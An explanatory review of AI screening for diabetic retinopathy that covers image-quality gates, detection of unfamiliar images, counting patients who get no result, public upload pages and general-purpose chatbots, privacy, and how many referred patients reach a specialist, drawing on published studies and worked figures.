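A sharp photograph can still be unsuitable if it differs from those the program was tested on, because it comes from an untested camera or shows an unusual eye. The simplest safeguard is to check the camera model, which can be recorded in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The 2021 version of IDx-DR accepts DICOM files. Ordinary image files often lose the camera model when people edit or share them.

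A quality gate can accept an image, request a retake or refer the patient. An operator who learns what went wrong can often fix it by moving the camera, darkening the room or dilating the pupils. But the number of attempts needs a limit, because each retake gives the gate another chance to accept an unreadable image. If a gate wrongly accepted 10% of unreadable images and its errors were independent, an eye that yields only unreadable images would have a 47% chance of being accepted within six attempts.

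A person who still has no readable image needs an eye examination. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* (2023) describes a New York programme that follows up such patients as though it had found severe disease. It also does not clear a person who has one healthy eye and one unreadable eye. In Liberia, by contrast, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues counted a person as readable if either eye was (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, 2026). That rule gives more people a result, but disease in the unreadable eye can go unnoticed.

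### How software judges quality and unfamiliarity

The older approach to assessing image quality is to calculate features that an engineer has chosen. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) uses six. Average brightness shows over- or underexposure. Filters that pick out thin, tube-like shapes show whether the vessels are visible. Another feature measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and these changes are gradual in a blurred picture. Entropy measures variety in the pixel values and is low when much of the image is uniform. The other two are a general-purpose quality score and the ratio of peak to average brightness. These features can show an operator why a picture failed, but they measure quality only indirectly, since a speckled, noisy image can also have high entropy.

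The newer approach trains a neural network on images that people have graded for quality. In *FundaQ-8*, Lee and Asnir (2025) scored 1,800 photographs on eight criteria, including how much of the retina was in view and whether the anatomy was visible. They then trained a network to predict a quality score between 0 and 1. The developer still has to choose the score below which the software rejects an image.

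Detecting unfamiliar images is a different problem, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of image that might be submitted. In one common method, a neural network condenses each image into a list of numbers. The developer records the lists for familiar images and rejects any new image whose list is too far from them. Another method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is unlike the training images. The disease classifier's confidence is a weaker guide, because neural networks can give extreme scores to images unlike those they were trained on.

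Unfamiliarity detectors also reject good images. If the developer sets the limit so that 95% of familiar images pass, about 50 suitable images in every 1,000 will fail.

### Testing the gate

The usual test of a quality gate compares its decisions with those of human graders. The results should include both the share of unreadable images that the gate rejects and the share of readable images that it accepts, because overall agreement can be misleading. *EFIQA* (2026), which proposes a quality checker based on retinal anatomy, uses 5,164 smartphone images, 95% of them labelled gradable. A gate that accepted every one of those images would agree with the labels 95% of the time.

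The program that Duggal and colleagues chose for their clinics accepted every eye that human graders could read, but also 46 of the 50 that they could not. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataract, but none of the four that the program rejected did. IDx-DR rejected a far larger share of unreadable images. In the study by Hunfeld and colleagues, it rejected 5.1% of all available images although eye doctors could read them, and accepted 2.8% that the doctors could not read. It rejected the images of 29% of the patients whom staff managed to photograph, so it must have rejected roughly nine in ten of the unreadable images.

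Human judgements of image quality are uncertain. In Liberia, two graders agreed on the retinopathy grade of 118 out of 120 images, but on the quality of only 106. Public image collections can also contain errors. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, audited 5,318 images labelled by disease and removed 942 because identical pictures had conflicting labels. Anyone testing a gate on public images should audit the quality labels in the same way and check that the test images come from a different source than the training images. Lee and Asnir trained their network on images from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, and tested it on EyeQ, whose images also come from Kaggle.

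A stricter test is whether the gate removes the images that the classifier would have got wrong. This requires a dilated examination of every person and a classifier result for every image, including the images that failed and the people they came from. Poschkamp and colleagues could do this with RetCAD, which scores every image for quality and disease, and they found that its accuracy rose with image quality.

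The study also found that RetCAD's quality gate passed many images that an eye doctor could not read. RetCAD marks images that score below 25 out of 100 for quality as unsuitable, but the images the doctor called uninterpretable scored 32 on average. Only one doctor rated the images, on an informal scale, so the exact gap is uncertain.

To validate an unfamiliarity detector, researchers need images that played no part in building it. These should include obviously wrong images, such as scans of other organs, and nearly acceptable ones, such as retinal photographs from an untested camera, which are harder to catch and more likely to occur in a clinic. Researchers also need enough images to estimate how often the detector fails. One public collection used by *EFIQA* has 216 images, but the paper evaluates its method on 194 of them, leaving out the 22 in the "outlier" class. A detector that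 caught all 22 could still be missing up to 13% of such images, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

Sourav and colleagues warn that classifiers can be unreliable when images are taken differently or when cut-offs do not carry over to new data. A detector's limit is likely to have the same problems, so clinics should check how many good local images it rejects. The classifier can still get an image wrong after it passes, because passing means only that the image is similar to the tested images by the detector's measure.

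### Counting people who get no result

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 have the disease. The software can't read the images of 100 people, 20 of whom have the disease. It finds 72 of the other 80 people with the disease and wrongly flags 82 (10%) of the 820 healthy people with readable images. Its accuracy depends on what happens to the 100 people without a result.

| What happens to the 100 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
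|---|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 90% (72 of 80) | 90% (738 of 820) | 154 |
| They get no follow-up | 72% (72 of 100) | 91% (818 of 900) | 154 |
| The clinic refers them all | 92% (92 of 100) | 82% (738 of 900) | 254 |
| Retakes rescue half, and the clinic refers the rest | 91% (91 of 100) | 86% (774 of 900) | 217 |

The last row assumes that 10 of the 50 people whose retaken images were readable have the disease, and that the software is as accurate on their new images as on the others. Retakes would then avoid 37 referrals, but the software would miss one case.

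The 90% in the first row describes the classifier, while the other rows describe what happens to patients. Reporting only the first row can make a program with a strict gate look better than it is, because rejecting difficult images improves its score. Counting every referral as a success can also mislead, since a program that rejected every image and referred every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%. A study should therefore report accuracy on readable images, accuracy for everyone, and the share of people without a result.

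The German data show the same pattern. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 90.2% among people with a result, but 52.7% when Poschkamp and colleagues counted everyone without a result as missed. If the clinic instead referred everyone without a result, sensitivity would be 94% (295 of 313) and specificity 57% (798 of 1,403). It would refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software gave no result.

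### How often images fail in practice

The best-known account of an image-quality gate in use is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand using Google's retinopathy program and interviewed them about it. The program was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. Previously, nurses sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait ten weeks for an answer.

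The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Editing is risky because a brighter or sharper image may pass the quality check without containing more information about the retina. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

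*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that, as a result, the researchers had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This reduced unnecessary journeys but lost some of the benefit of autonomous software, because a specialist again had to look at the images. A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), had specialists check every image. It referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor vision.

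The Thai fieldwork is now more than six years old, but newer studies of other programs still report high failure rates. Sam and colleagues found that 11.7% of their 1,357 participants in Liberia had no gradable eye. They had already excluded 232 adults whom staff could not photograph adequately, 198 of them because of dense cataract alone. Counting both groups, 391 of 1,589 adults (25%) had no usable image. Of the 1,357 participants, 80 knew they had diabetes, and 28 of those (35%) had no gradable eye.

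| Study | Pupils dilated | Judged by | No usable image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poschkamp and colleagues, German hospital | No | Software | 33% of patients |
| Sam and colleagues, Liberian outpatients | No | Software, then human graders | 25% of adults |
| *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, handheld camera | No | Human grader | 29% of images |
| Duggal and colleagues, Indian health centre | No, but patients sat in a dark room | Human graders | 7% of eyes |

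The pivotal trials, in which operators could usually retake pictures and dilate pupils, had failure rates of 1–4%. The dark room, which widens the pupils naturally, probably contributed to the lower rate in India. But the studies differ in whether they count patients, images or eyes, and in their patients' age and health, so comparing their rates does not isolate the effect of any one change.

An unreadable image can be a sign of eye disease. In the handheld-camera study, 69% of the unreadable images came from eyes with a clouded lens, and 37 eyes needed urgent cataract surgery. Some people with unreadable images later have readable ones without treatment. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had unreadable images.

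### Strict and lenient gates

A strict gate protects accuracy but leaves more people without a result. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that, in a large British research cohort, participants with unreadable images were older, poorer and in worse health than the others, and more likely to be from a non-White ethnic background. If these people don't attend a follow-up examination, a strict gate may leave those at highest risk unscreened. Rejections also use up specialists' time. In *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* (2021), 54.9% of referrals were for people with at least one eye that graders could not assess.

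A lenient quality check gives more people a result, but some of those results are unreliable. In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested software in Dominica with its usual prompts for retakes switched off, so that it graded every image. A human grader could not read the images of either eye for 52 patients, and the software cleared 20 of them. The prompts are meant to prevent such results.

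Poschkamp and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they ran a strict program and a lenient one on the same patients. In calculating referral figures, they assumed that the clinic refers everyone without a result.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's cut-off | RetCAD, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 1,145 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 |
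| People with severe retinopathy not referred | 2 | 13 | 2 |

RetCAD with the manufacturer's cut-off saved the most appointments but missed 13 of the 134 people with severe disease. With the lower cut-off, it missed no more of these people than IDx-DR and referred fewer people overall. So a lenient image-quality check can work if the disease cut-off is low enough to make up for the poorer images. The comparison favours RetCAD somewhat, because the team tuned the lower cut-off on these same patients and IDx-DR worked without retakes or dilation.

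A gate could let software report disease from an imperfect image but require a good one to clear a patient. A haemorrhage visible in a poor picture is still a reason to refer the patient, while the absence of haemorrhages in such a picture is only weak evidence that the eye is healthy. The Bronx programme already applies a similar rule, counting a person as positive if one eye shows retinopathy and the other is unreadable. Reporting disease from imperfect images would need its own validation, because blur and dust can resemble disease and add false alarms.

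For a clinic using autonomous software, the safer choice is to require a strict standard of image quality for negative results, with retakes, a dark room and dilation where staff can do it safely. Dilation can very occasionally trigger a sudden rise in eye pressure, which happened to two of 6,760 people in a study cited by Hunfeld and colleagues. Where specialists are scarce, having one review the rejected images first, as in Thailand, avoids some unnecessary journeys. Either way, the clinic must be able to examine people whose images remain unreadable. In Liberia, only 218 of the 739 people referred for unreadable images or other eye problems attended the eye clinic. One of those who attended had referable retinopathy that the graders could not see in the photographs.

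## Open upload pages and general-purpose chatbots

An open upload page has no staff to choose the camera, retake a blurred picture or notice an absurd result. The software must get all the information it needs from the uploaded file or from a member of the public. A maker can test for most of the resulting problems before launch.

### Files from anywhere

The basic test needs images from people whose eyes specialists have examined through dilated pupils. The maker copies each image in the ways a member of the public might, then runs the software on the original and the copy. The eye is the same in both, so only the copying can change the result. If the software flags 180 of 200 people with the disease from the original files and 160 from phone pictures of a screen, its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%. The maker should also count how many individual results changed. If ten people with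 the disease go from "refer" to "clear" and ten others with the disease go the opposite way, the sensitivity stays the same even though twenty results have changed.

A patient who can see a retinal photograph only in a hospital's online portal will probably take a screenshot. If the portal shows a 45-degree photograph 600 pixels wide, the screenshot has about 13 pixels per degree of retina, well below the 22 that IDx-DR requires. Enlarging it on the phone would not add detail.

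A phone picture of a screen adds glare, tilt and wavy bands where the camera's grid of pixels interferes with the screen's. Messaging apps often compress pictures, which can erase a microaneurysm only a few pixels wide. Makers should produce test images with these flaws using real phones, monitors and apps, because a blur filter doesn't reproduce all of the effects. They can then find the level of compression at which sensitivity starts to fall and refuse files compressed further.

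Phone pictures can also arrive sideways. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) rotated brain scans, chest X-rays and OCT scans of the retina. The vision-language models they tested, which take both pictures and text, did worse on all three, probably because their training images were mostly upright.

An unknown camera is harder to imitate, and its effect on accuracy can be drastic. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, to detect any retinopathy in an Indian collection of 516 photographs. Within that collection, its sensitivity was 75% and its specificity 81%. On 1,600 photographs from a second collection, it flagged almost all of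 them, with 98% sensitivity and 0.8% specificity.

Phone cameras may be a particular weakness. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained on eye images with models pretrained on ordinary pictures across ten public collections. The eye models fell furthest behind on the only collection taken with mobile phones, where their area under the ROC curve was 0.16 lower, though that collection also differed in its patients and labels. A maker should therefore test on images from many cameras, including phones with lens adapters, and keep images from a few camera models out of development.

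### Visitors the software was not built for

Retinopathy can be worse in one eye than in the other, and a visitor may have a picture of only one. Suppose a third of people with referable disease have it in one eye only. If each person uploads a picture of one eye chosen at random, one in six people with referable disease will send the eye without it, and software that never misread an image would still have a sensitivity of only 83%.

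To test for this, the maker submits only the healthy eye of people with disease in the other and checks that the page never clears the person. It is also useful to submit the same eye twice, labelled once as left and once as right. Software can detect the mislabelled picture because the optic nerve head lies on the nose side of the macula, so it appears on opposite sides in pictures of the two eyes. The test should also include mirrored pictures, which some phones save and which would defeat this check.

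Software with IDx-DR's corrected specificity of 90.7% would flag about 93 of every 1,000 visitors without diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which they almost certainly don't have. A negative result can do more harm than a false alarm if a visitor with glaucoma takes it to mean that the eye is healthy. Makers can measure this risk by running the software on images of other eye diseases and counting how many it clears.

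IDx-DR's trial excluded people already under treatment, who may have laser scars. Most makers would do better to ask about diabetes, treatment and symptoms before accepting a file than to claim accuracy for everyone. These questions need testing too. A tester can pose as someone with sudden floaters and try every route through the page, including going back to change an answer, to see whether any route gives an all-clear.

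### Repeated and absurd uploads

A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, but a visitor who dislikes a "refer" result can crop the picture, brighten it or find another one. At 87.2% sensitivity, a diseased eye has a 12.8% chance of a false clear result on one upload. If the errors on three pictures of that eye were unrelated, the chance of at least one false clear result would be 34%. The real figure would be lower, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same eye. IDx-DR's results hardly varied in its consistency test, but nobody was trying to change them.

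The maker can submit, say, ten slightly altered copies of every image from people with the disease and report the share of people who get at least one all-clear. If that share is high, the page can keep showing a "refer" result even if a later upload gets an all-clear. Without user accounts, this works only until the visitor switches to another phone.

Some uploaded files won't show a retina. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 survey, describes a general vision-language model that reported signs of glaucoma in a photograph of a cat's eye. Many members of the public will read "upload a photo of your eye" and take a close-up of the outside of the eye, which is the most likely mistake.

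Makers should collect several hundred files that are not retinal photographs, including selfies, photos of pets, OCT scans, drawings and computer-generated retinas, and check that none of them gets a result about disease. If a gate passed this test but still missed 1% of such files, and 2,000 of a page's 100,000 uploads were not retinal photographs, 20 people would get a meaningless result.

### Testing the people who will use the page

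*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) lists the standards that makers of medical software follow in the United States. One of them, IEC 62366, covers usability engineering, which means finding the mistakes users make and changing the design to prevent them. Users of an upload page without staff make decisions that a nurse would otherwise make, so usability testing has to cover those decisions.

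Participants should resemble likely visitors, including people who shouldn't use the tool because they have symptoms, have had treatment or don't have diabetes. Some should be older, have poor sight or find reading difficult.

To check whether people can tell if the tool is meant for them, the tester shows each participant the opening page and asks whether they would go ahead. A clinician who doesn't know the participant's answer then interviews them and decides whether they should. The overall percentage of correct decisions can hide the dangerous error, which is an unsuitable person going ahead. If 80 of 100 participants are suitable and all of them go ahead, but so do 10 of the 20 unsuitable ones, then 90% of participants decided correctly even though half of the unsuitable people went ahead.

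To check whether participants understand a negative result, the tester should have them explain it in their own words and then ask questions that have a wrong answer, such as "Could you still have diabetic retinopathy?", "Would this have found glaucoma?" and "When is your next eye examination due?" Asking people whether they understood is of little use, because most will say yes. A participant who thinks they no longer need the next examination has misunderstood the result, even if they found the page clear.

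To learn what people would do next, the tester describes a situation, such as a clear result followed a week later by a shower of floaters, or a "refer" result for someone who has no eye doctor. A good answer includes whom the person would contact and how soon.

The maker should set the pass marks in advance and recruit enough people to show that the page meets them. If the goal is to show that more than 85% of users understand a negative result, 90 right answers from 100 people are not enough, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 83%. With 270 right answers from 300 people, the lower end is 86%. If 90% of people succeed at each of the three stages, and success at one doesn't affect the others, only 73% get through all three.

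People don't always do what they tell a tester they would, so the most convincing study would ask people with diabetes to obtain their own retinal photographs, upload them at home without help and then have a dilated eye examination, whatever the software reported. It would measure sensitivity and specificity under the conditions of public use and count the people who gave up before getting a result.

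### Three published web tools

The Simple Mobile AI Retina Tracker (SMART) runs on any device with an internet connection, including basic smartphones. Its developers presented it at the Endocrine Society's 2025 annual meeting. According to Endocrine News' *AI-Powered Mobile Retina Tracker Screens for Diabetic Eye Disease with 99% Accuracy* (2025), they trained and validated it on several thousand images from collections on six continents. They report that it detects and stages diabetic retinopathy with over 99% accuracy in under a second, and that health professionals at several institutions confirmed its reliability and usability.

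Accuracy is the share of all results that are right, and it can be high while sensitivity is poor. If 50 of 1,000 people have the disease, software that misses 10 of them and makes no other mistakes is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of 80%. Endocrine News gives no sensitivity or specificity, and no results for new patients examined by a specialist or for members of the public. The developers describe SMART as a tool for eye doctors and primary-care clinics. The conference claim is a reason to test SMART further, but it isn't enough to justify offering it on a public web page.

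REMEDIS is a cloud service for hospitals that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration and epiretinal membrane (a layer of scar tissue over the macula). The hospital sends the image over a secure connection, and a physician reviews the result and a map of the areas that influenced it. In *REMEDIS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 87% for diabetic retinopathy in a clinical trial in Korea. Specificity had been 99% during development, so false alarms among people without the disease rose from about 1 in 100 to 13 in 100.

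Lee and colleagues don't report the number of patients in the trial, the share of images that were unreadable, or confidence intervals. They call the trial prospective but also say its images were set aside from a retrospective collection, so it isn't clear whether the software read new patients' images as they arrived. The abstract gives an average area under the ROC curve above 0.94, but the results table gives 0.93.

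Testing for four diseases can also increase the number of false alarms. Specificity for the four conditions ranged from 85% to 88%. If the errors were unrelated, 44% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, and 15% would even if the errors overlapped completely. A physician can dismiss many of these, but a person at home has nobody to do so. The developers list wider validation and regulatory approval as future steps.

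RetinoCare is closer to an open page, although its makers designed it for health workers in Indonesian clinics. The user uploads a photograph and gets a severity grade and advice on referral. Adrian, Pandelaki and colleagues (2026), in *RetinoCare*, report 87.5% accuracy, but the test was flawed. The team copied images from the rarer grades until all five grades had 1,805, before dividing the collection into training and test sets. The public collection they used had only 193 images of severe retinopathy, so each appeared about nine times. Almost every severe image in the test set must have had an identical copy in the training set. The program could therefore have recognised the picture instead of the disease, and its accuracy on new patients is probably lower.

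### Chatbots and the Gemini pilot

General-purpose chatbots also accept images, so a person with a retinal photograph doesn't need any of these tools. Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults reported turning to AI with health questions during the previous twelve months. Hunt and colleagues point out that chatbot companies neither train these models for a specific diagnostic task nor market them as medical devices.

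Vaz-Pereira, Vilaverde and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Agreement Between a General-Purpose AI Model and Retinal Specialists*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 66 photographs from 35 patients of one retina specialist. They uploaded the photographs through the public web page on 12 October 2025 and asked for the most likely diagnosis. A second specialist diagnosed the same photographs. Ten eyes had diabetic retinopathy, seven were normal and the rest had a wide range of other conditions.

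The treating specialist's diagnosis was the reference. A partial match, such as the right disease at the wrong stage, counted as three-quarters of a full match. The second specialist scored 80% (95% confidence interval 72% to 87%) and Gemini scored 26% (16% to 36%), so Gemini's answer didn't match the reference even partially for at least 43 of the 66 eyes.

The study is small, and most patients contributed both eyes, so it provides less information than a study of 66 separate people would. The researchers used one question and recorded one answer per picture. The treating specialist also had the patients' histories and other scans, and she sorted Gemini's replies into disease categories.

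Her extra information explains part of the gap. Gemini's diagnoses matched those of the second specialist, who had only the pictures, 52% of the time, twice as often as they matched the reference. But the second specialist matched the reference 80% of the time using the same pictures, so missing information can't explain most of Gemini's low score. The task was also open-ended diagnosis, which is harder than deciding whom to refer, because a chatbot that misdiagnoses a diseased eye may still send the patient to the right doctor.

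### Tests of newer models

By June 2026, Gu, Yang and colleagues were testing newer chatbots through their public web pages (*Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models*, 2026). The test used multiple-choice questions about retinal cases, mainly with OCT scans. On the 151 questions that required reading an image, accuracy ranged from 50% for DeepSeek V4 to 74% for Gemini 3, with ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking at 73%. The models were given the patient's history and a list of possible answers, which makes the task easier than reading a photograph alone.

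Sensitivity and specificity figures come mostly from tests on public image collections. The table shows results for models given instructions but no example images.

| Model | What it had to detect | Image collection | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mtmDR | Messidor-2 | 57% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, adjusted cut-off | mtmDR | Messidor-2 | 88% | 63% |
| Grok-2 | mtmDR | Messidor-2 | 22% | 94% |
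| Gemini 1.5 Pro | mtmDR | Messidor-2 | 62% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | Any retinopathy | IDRiD | 67% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Any retinopathy | DeepDRiD | 46% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Any retinopathy | IDRiD | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Any retinopathy | DeepDRiD | 73% | 75% |

The mtmDR results come from Hunt and colleagues and the others from Nouyed and colleagues. In most rows, the model missed far more disease than it wrongly reported, which is the wrong balance for screening. Hunt and colleagues raised GPT-4o's sensitivity to 88% by moving the cut-off on its scores, but the model then flagged more than a third of people without the disease. Someone typing a question into a chat window can't move the cut-off, so they get a sensitivity closer to the 57%.

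The Messidor-2 figures may also be too high, because the images are public and the companies may have used them in training. Abràmoff, one of the three authors, had a financial stake in the company that developed IDx-DR, but his team published its code so that others can repeat the test.

The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash don't show how well they detect referable disease. "Any retinopathy" includes eyes with only a few microaneurysms, which are easy to miss and don't need referral, so sensitivity for referable disease could be higher. The fall in GPT-5.2's sensitivity between the two collections is more worrying for a public tool, because it dropped by 22 percentage points even though the model received the same kind of instruction for both.

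Restrepo and colleagues directly tested open models, which developers can build into their own web pages, on referable retinopathy. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, general models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, averaged 52% accuracy and an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Versions of MedGemma, a Google model for medical use, averaged 78% and 0.84.

These scores apply only to the versions tested. Nouyed and colleagues tested a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, and within about six months ChatGPT users had GPT-5.5. Newer models may read retinal photographs much better, and a poor score for GPT-4o is no evidence against them. A good score should not be applied to an untested later version either.

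Realistic tests are also rare. Zhang et al. (2025) systematically reviewed language models in ophthalmology and counted 45 studies that used real patients' data, but only four that examined a model in actual use. *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, a 2026 review, describes image reading as still inconsistent, especially for disease staging and open-ended diagnosis.

### What a better score would not supply

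Even if a chatbot matched IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity on a good test, the company could replace the model the next day. Vaz-Pereira and colleagues could not control which version of Gemini answered them or how much its replies varied. Gu and colleagues asked each question three times in separate chats, and each chatbot gave the same answer all three times on only about 58–61% of the questions. A user can therefore get different answers from the same file.

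Chatbots also come without a tested check for image quality. Cheng and colleagues gave older models retinal photographs too poor to read, and the best model, MedGemma, recognised 78% as poor. A developer's prompt can make this worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of badly distorted brain scans as poor when it could reply freely, but 5% when it had to use a fixed format. A web page that forces a chatbot to choose between "refer" and "clear" may remove the only warning that the picture is unreadable.

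A chatbot also has no referral route, so it can advise an eye examination but doesn't book one, tell a clinic or check whether the person went. False reassurance is a danger in any field of medicine. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, as Tanatarova reports. A chatbot's answers also go wrong when users leave out relevant facts, according to Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*. For example, a person might upload a retinal photograph without mentioning new floaters, which would be the most urgent fact.

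### Privacy and security of uploaded images

Fundus photographs contain biometric identifiers, as *How far can DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI see in ophthalmology diagnosis* points out. The blood vessel pattern differs from person to person, so deleting the name from a file doesn't make it anonymous, and patients can't change the pattern after a leak as they could a password.

Consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records held by doctors and insurers, according to Benton. A retinal photograph can therefore have much less legal protection once a patient uploads it than it has in a clinic's records. OpenAI now lets American adults connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, according to The News International's *Is sharing health data with ChatGPT worth the risk?* (2026), so an uploaded photograph could be stored alongside a full medical history.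 In a Pew survey cited by Tanatarova, 51% of Americans worried about the privacy and security of their data when AI is used in health care.

Makers of upload pages can test how they handle images. A screenshot from a hospital portal may show the patient's name and date of birth, and a phone picture may contain hidden data about where it was taken. The maker can upload images containing an invented name and location, request their deletion, and then check for remaining data on the server, in its logs and backups, and at any outside company that received the data. Advertising and analytics code needs particular attention because it can reveal to other companies that someone visited a page about diabetic eye disease.

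Uploads can also threaten the server, since an attacker can hide harmful code in a file that looks like an image. A common defence is to extract the pixels in an isolated part of the system, save them as a new file and discard the original. This conversion can shrink or compress the picture, so the maker also has to test accuracy on the converted files.

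## Referral, and what protects people whose disease is missed

Users of an upload page or chatbot usually receive only a message advising them to see an eye specialist or reporting that nothing was found. Advice to see a specialist prevents blindness only if the person reaches a clinic that can treat them. A report that nothing was found can be wrong, and someone who believes it has no reason to seek help.

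### How many people act on a referral

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Tanzania, published in 2026, which enrolled 2,378 people with diabetes at 24 hospitals. Half got an immediate result from software, then face-to-face advice from a health worker. The other half had standard screening, in which hospital staff graded the photographs later and phoned patients with the result and the same advice. Among people with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the software group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the trial team's page at the International Centre for Eye Health, *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

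The protocol makes this a demanding test because a missed case would usually count as a person who did not attend. In *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) planned to measure attendance among everyone whom British graders judged to have referable disease or unreadable images, including people the software had cleared. The research assistant who recorded attendance did not know which group each patient was in.

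Even so, nearly two-thirds of the people in the software group who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks. The eight-week limit also somewhat favoured the software, because standard results usually took two to four weeks to arrive, which left those patients less time to act. Anyone who attended after the limit counted as not attending. The wait for grading could explain most of the 26-day difference in average time to attendance.

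The trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of in-person advice, because the software group got both. A human grader in the clinic might have had the same effect. The trial was also too small to show whether more people had treatment or kept their sight. Chen and Chen note that few studies of screening software follow patients that far.

Attendance at referral appointments can matter more than the software's accuracy. If 100 people have referable disease, the software flags 87 of them, and 36% of those flagged attend, about 31 people reach a specialist. Raising the software's sensitivity to 97% would bring that to about 35, while raising attendance to 50% at the original sensitivity would bring it to about 44.

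### What gets people to the clinic

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six earlier studies. People referred after screening with AI were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low because the results varied widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Four of the six studies were also not randomised. The table also includes the Tanzanian trial.

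| Study | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group | Time allowed | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, randomised | 35.9% | 18.2% | 8 weeks | Human grading, result by phone weeks later |
| Rwanda, randomised | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months | Result 3–5 days later, by text and phone |
| US young people, randomised | 64% | 22% | 6 months | Advice to everyone to have an eye examination |
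| US adults in primary care | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months | Routine referral of everyone, in an earlier period |
| US university eye service | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days | Remote human grading, in an earlier period |
| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks | Human grading, in an earlier period |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% (the review gives both) | Not stated | Human grading, on alternate weeks |

The Rwandan trial provides the clearest evidence on whether faster results increase attendance after referral. Software assessed everyone, and the researchers then randomised people with referable disease to receive their results immediately or a few days later. Immediate results raised attendance by 12 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

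The two largest gains, in American young people and primary-care patients, should be interpreted differently. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports that software flagged 25 of 81 young people and that 16 of the 25 (64%) then saw an eye care provider, as did 18 of 82 (22%) in the comparison group. All 25 had just heard that the software had found signs of disease, while the comparison group were mostly healthy people whom staff had told to book a routine check. The counts are more useful than the percentages. About the same number in each group saw a provider, but none of the 18 in the comparison group had diabetic eye disease. In the software group, a retina specialist's review of the photographs implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged did.

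Many patients also miss follow-up visits after human-graded screening. Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, traced 3,121 screening examinations in Pennsylvania after which graders had recommended a visit to an eye care provider. Only 32.3% led to a recorded visit within 180 days, rising to 42.7% among people with proliferative disease. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because some patients may have seen providers outside the network. Attendance was 38% when staff contacted the patient on the same or next day, 35% when they made contact after 15 to 30 days, and 22% when nobody recorded any contact. In this service, contacting patients within a month seems to have mattered more than contacting them immediately. Whether staff wrote, phoned or spoke in person made no clear difference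 after adjustment for other factors.

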